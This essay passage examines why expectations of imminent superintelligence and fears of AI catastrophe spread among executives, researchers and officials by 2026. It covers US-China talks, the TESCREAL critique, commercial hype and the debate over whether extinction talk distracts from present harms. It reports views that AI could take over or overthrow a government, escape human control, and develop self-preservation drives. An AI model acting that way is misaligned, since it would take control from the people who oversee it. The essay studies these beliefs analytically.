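A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though it was unclear what would count as one. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In the Chinese account of their next meeting, two months later, Xi still used the term "AI".

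On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped the talks would let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is closer to the fear itself than the change of name is. But a government could want this simply to prevent accidents and misunderstandings with today's AI, and Bessent expected the two countries to go on competing.

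On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI always to remain under human control.

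BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence but not what it meant. The most concrete result concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting otherwise produced promises of cooperation but no major breakthrough.

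### Officials who share the belief

Some people in and around government use "superintelligence" in the same sense as AI researchers. In September RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, published a strategy for "an uncertain path to superintelligence". *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises its advice as keeping every option open (Clark, 2026). RAND wants the government to pay now for safety research, ways to verify future agreements, and emergency plans. This policy suits someone who thinks superintelligence is possible but does not know when it will come.

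Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates its own research. He thinks that if people built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%, and that a swarm of AIs might overthrow a government as early as 2027. He favours slowing down now, but the government, which employed him to work on these dangers, has not adopted his conclusion.

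In Congress, the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's warning in November by urging her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders also cited Hinton's warnings about machines escaping human control. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and Ansari responded to the latest warning by saying that Congress could not wait until 2027.

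## Why did these beliefs spread?

In the 1990s, the expectation that machines would soon surpass people was found mostly in science fiction and on a few mailing lists. By 2026, company heads, prize-winning scientists and members of Congress shared it. Scholars and critics have offered five explanations. Several could be right at once, since one cause may start a belief and another keep it going. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

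| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Evidence of fast progress | forecasts move later as well as earlier, as the results come in |
| A close network | experts outside the network hold sharply different views |
| An older ideology | believers also accept the ideology's other ideas |
| Religious patterns | belief survives failed dates, and salvation accompanies doom |
| Commercial interest | forecasts grow bolder when companies need money, and companies avoid costly pauses |

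### Evidence of fast progress

The simplest explanation is that people saw AI improve. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, recalls that as late as 2021 people tended to think civilisation-changing AI was decades away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, the most ambitious of the time, had a median about 30 years away. Many estimates fell below ten years as language models improved.

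Forecasts have since moved in both directions. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus users pushed back their date for "weakly general AI". The AI Futures Project pushed back its dates in 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. Forecasters who only wanted to keep people alarmed would have had little reason to push their dates back.

But evidence alone does not explain when opinion shifted most. Two years after GPT-3, AI researchers had hardly changed their forecast of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The forecast date moved much earlier only after ChatGPT appeared, although GPT-4 and the survey's wider sample may explain part of the change. Using a system, or watching others use it, may persuade people more than reading about its test scores.

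Progress in AI also explains why people expect AGI soon better than it explains why they fear it. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AGI moved several years earlier, but their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster rose only slightly.

### A network that trains its members

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the AI-risk community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and decides to work on AI risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped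 her career are also shaping what governments and journalists think about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues identify four practices that sustain the community: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These practices reinforce one another. For example, a forecast of AGI within ten years makes a career in safety seem urgent, and the people who choose that career write the next forecasts. Members carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building an intellectual community outside universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

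Much of this would be true of cancer research, which also has courses, prizes and career paths. To show that the network produces the belief, we have to compare its members with outsiders who know as much about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* allows a rough comparison. Severin Field asked AI experts how much they agreed with a set of statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaged the answers within three groups.

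| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
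| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups differ on the first four statements as sharply as the network explanation requires. Their views on the last two are much closer, and all three lean towards agreeing with both statements.

However, only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for instance). Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was based. The gap would also look the same whether the network taught people these views or attracted people who already held them. To tell the difference, somebody would have to question people before they joined the network and again a few years later.

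Larger surveys suggest that the network strengthens the fear but is not its only source. Leaders of the AI-risk community rate the danger much higher than AI researchers in general do, but even researchers who had thought little about the subject did not dismiss it. Some of them may have picked up the idea from the news, where the network's members often appear, but they had little training within the network itself.

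The idea is older than the network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come closer as machines became more capable.

Katja Grace and Gregory Lewis argued against the Great Filter argument that AI destroys nearly every civilisation, and it never became popular on LessWrong. Members of the network evidently reject some arguments that make AI look more dangerous, at least when they see a flaw in them.

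### An older ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to older ideas. In a 2024 paper they named these ideas TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists hope our descendants, perhaps in very different forms, will settle space. Longtermists believe that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

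*The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarized by Jaiswal (2025), begins its argument with Francis Galton, whose followers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. It argues that twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and that the other six movements in the bundle have close ties to it. Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' overlapping membership, their preoccupation with IQ, and tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but accept that many people working on AGI do not share them.

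Separately from their argument about ancestry, they argue that engineers make a product safe by testing it for its intended use, and that a system meant to do everything has no particular use to test. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm their systems do.

The thesis fits the early history well. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all belonged to the Extropians list, and Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested in the first AGI companies. The thesis also helps explain why anyone founded such a company in 2010, ten years before the scaling laws gave investors a reason to think it might succeed.

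Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts part of the thesis. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* notes that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. The dispute with Torres is also largely about facts, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about it, whatever they think of the distant future.

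Häggström also objects to the evidence. He complains that Gebru and Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton as calling the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton said that those problems were happening now and needed urgent attention. In any case, an idea's ancestry is a poor guide to what its supporters believe. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which scientists use every day without sharing his views on eugenics.

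As the belief spread, its link with the other ideas weakened. Few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, campaigns against transhumanism.

Torres also predicts, according to Häggström, that safety advocates who now want to slow down will join the race as soon as they think they can control AI. Some probably will. PauseAI, for example, wants a halt only until people know how to control the technology, so a member who joined the race at that point would be acting consistently with the group's publicly stated position.

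### Apocalypse and salvation

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he argued that writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil follow the same pattern. They find the present world deeply flawed, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and promise that people will enter it in new and better bodies. God brings this about in the ancient texts, whereas in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books people escape death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci thought such promises also helped researchers win prestige and funding.

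Geraci wrote mainly about hope, but other critics see religion in the fear too. Torres has called TESCREAL a secular religion whose followers intend to build heaven themselves. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to people who dismiss existential risk from AI, quotes critics in the Washington Post to whom the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research". Brennan answers that atheists have long found purpose in trying to improve this world, and sees nothing sinister in that.

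The resemblance to apocalyptic belief is weak evidence of where these predictions came from, because any prediction of human extinction sounds apocalyptic, including an astronomer's warning about a large asteroid. A better test is whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive within their own lifetimes, as people hoping to escape death might. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions and did not find it. Over a third of the predictions, however, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which looks more like a habit than a response to evidence. In later surveys of AI researchers, though, the expected wait has shrunk by more than half.

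Yudkowsky partly fits the religious pattern, since he once found a meaning of life in the singularity and kept expecting it after his target date passed. But he gave up the comforting half of the belief and now expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Religious patterns may help explain why some early members held the idea so strongly, but they explain much less about a researcher who puts the risk at 5% in a short survey and carries on working as before.

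### Promises that raise money

Sociologists such as Harro van Lente study how expectations help create the technology they describe. A promise attracts money and recruits. Competitors then feel they have to match it, and the claim about the future gradually becomes a task that a whole industry is trying to complete. On this account, predictions of AGI could spread whether or not they were accurate.

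*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this idea to AI companies. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some uncertain date, so nobody can check it in the meantime. The lack of an agreed meaning for AGI also helps sustain the hype. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it for their own purposes by profits of at least $100 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves also gives the example of Worldcoin, a Sam Altman venture that offers proof of identity and financial services for a world full of AI. Altman can profit both from building AGI and from selling a remedy for its effects.

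The money at stake is large. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. The paper also claims that companies' changing timelines often reflect funding cycles, but it only lists predictions and doesn't compare their dates with those of funding rounds. Shane Legg's prediction, which is on the list, counts against the claim because he kept to 2028 before and after Google bought his company. The paper's dates are also unreliable. It places the March 2023 pause letter six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

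The commercial explanation has to account for AI companies' warnings as well as their promises. A commentary in The Wire Science suggests that companies find it cheaper to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm AI is already doing.

If AI companies' warnings were only advertising, we would expect the companies not to act on them when doing so would seriously hurt their business. But in 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release. Critics can reply that caution is also good marketing, because a model too dangerous to release must be impressive, and that strict rules may keep smaller competitors out. They may be right, but if releasing a model and withholding it both count as marketing, we can't use the company's behaviour to test whether its warnings are only advertising.

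Commercial interest cannot easily explain some of the warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. MIRI campaigns for a treaty that would stop the leading AI companies from building their main product.

People who expect AGI are more likely to found or join an AI company, investors tend to favour founders with bold plans, and the successful founders then reach a worldwide audience. This helps explain whose views became most prominent, even if the executives are sincere.

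Governments can also pass the expectation to one another. An official in Washington who doubts that AGI is near may still want to fund it if she thinks Chinese officials expect it soon, and her spending gives them a reason to fund it too. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Stargate, a $500 billion computing project endorsed by President Trump, as an example of how such expectations lead to the construction of buildings and power plants.

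### Did talk of extinction displace other concerns?

If companies warn about extinction to distract people from present harms, we would expect people who hear the warnings to care less about those harms. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have been divided over whether this happens. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms that existing systems cause, such as biased decisions, false information, loss of privacy and heavy energy use. AI safety researchers mainly study how to keep much more capable systems under control. Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he began working on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

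The division also shows in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by the terms they contained. Among co-authors who had written at least two of the papers, 83% of links joined people in the same category. About 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. Randomly shuffling the categories seldom produced as much separation, but that test is easy to pass, since people who study machine translation probably also write mostly with one another. The separation is also far from complete, as about half of the authors had used terms from both fields.

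The complaint about distraction predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant interviewed in 2022 said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but do not make it the greatest risk. After the open letters of 2023, a Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. He openly belongs to the safety side, so his finding warrants some caution. A plausible reason for the imbalance is that safety researchers generally accept that biased systems do harm, whereas many ethics researchers regard human extinction from AI as fiction and don't want to share funding with work on it.

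Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Work on biased hiring software would then qualify. They argue that this definition does not fit how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

Whether one topic crowds out another depends on whether the total attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, and 60 of them are about present harms. If stories about extinction double the total to 200 and the share on present harms falls to 40%, then

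200 × 0.40 = 80

so readers see 20 more articles about present harms than before. An ethics researcher could truthfully complain that her field's share had fallen by a third, and a safety researcher could truthfully reply that its coverage had grown by a third.

Häggström describes two early attempts to measure the effect. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding, and found that AI ethics gained substantially in the rest of 2023 after that year's letters. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so ethics might have gained even more without the letters. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems.

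Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments during 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

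Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, which produced the result most favourable to the critics, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

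*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. Participants saw a few headlines once and could give every danger a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

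The critics have a better case on funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy alone had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend. But showing that this money displaced other work would require knowing where it would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator concerned mainly with global poverty, so the money might have gone to malaria prevention rather than AI ethics.

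Warnings of extinction would be a poor way to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection between the end of humanity and their own lives. They say their own tests of messages confirmed that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Polls in 2026 also found Americans more worried about such nearer harms than about extinction. The fear of extinction seems to have spread further among researchers, executives and officials than among the public, whom critics thought it would distract.

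### Causes and truth

A belief can spread for reasons that have little to do with evidence and still be correct. Germs do cause disease, even though most people believe this because a parent or teacher told them so, and soap companies make money from the belief. Likewise, showing that a forecaster owns shares in an AI company or learned about AGI on a web forum does not refute the forecast.

The way a belief spread does affect how much its popularity should count as evidence. Suppose that a person is twice as likely to reach a certain conclusion if it is true as if it is false. If ten people reach it independently, their agreement multiplies the odds in its favour by

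2¹⁰ = 1,024

If one person's statement doubles the odds that a belief is true, ten people's statements still only double the odds when nine of them copied the tenth. A statement doesn't change the odds at all if the person would have made it whether or not it was true, as a salesman might.

An executive's prediction of AGI during a funding round may be weak evidence, because the company benefits if investors believe it. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 deserves more weight, because he knew the technology well and was raising doubts about his own life's work. People who became worried because Hinton was worried add little further evidence unless they also examined the arguments themselves.
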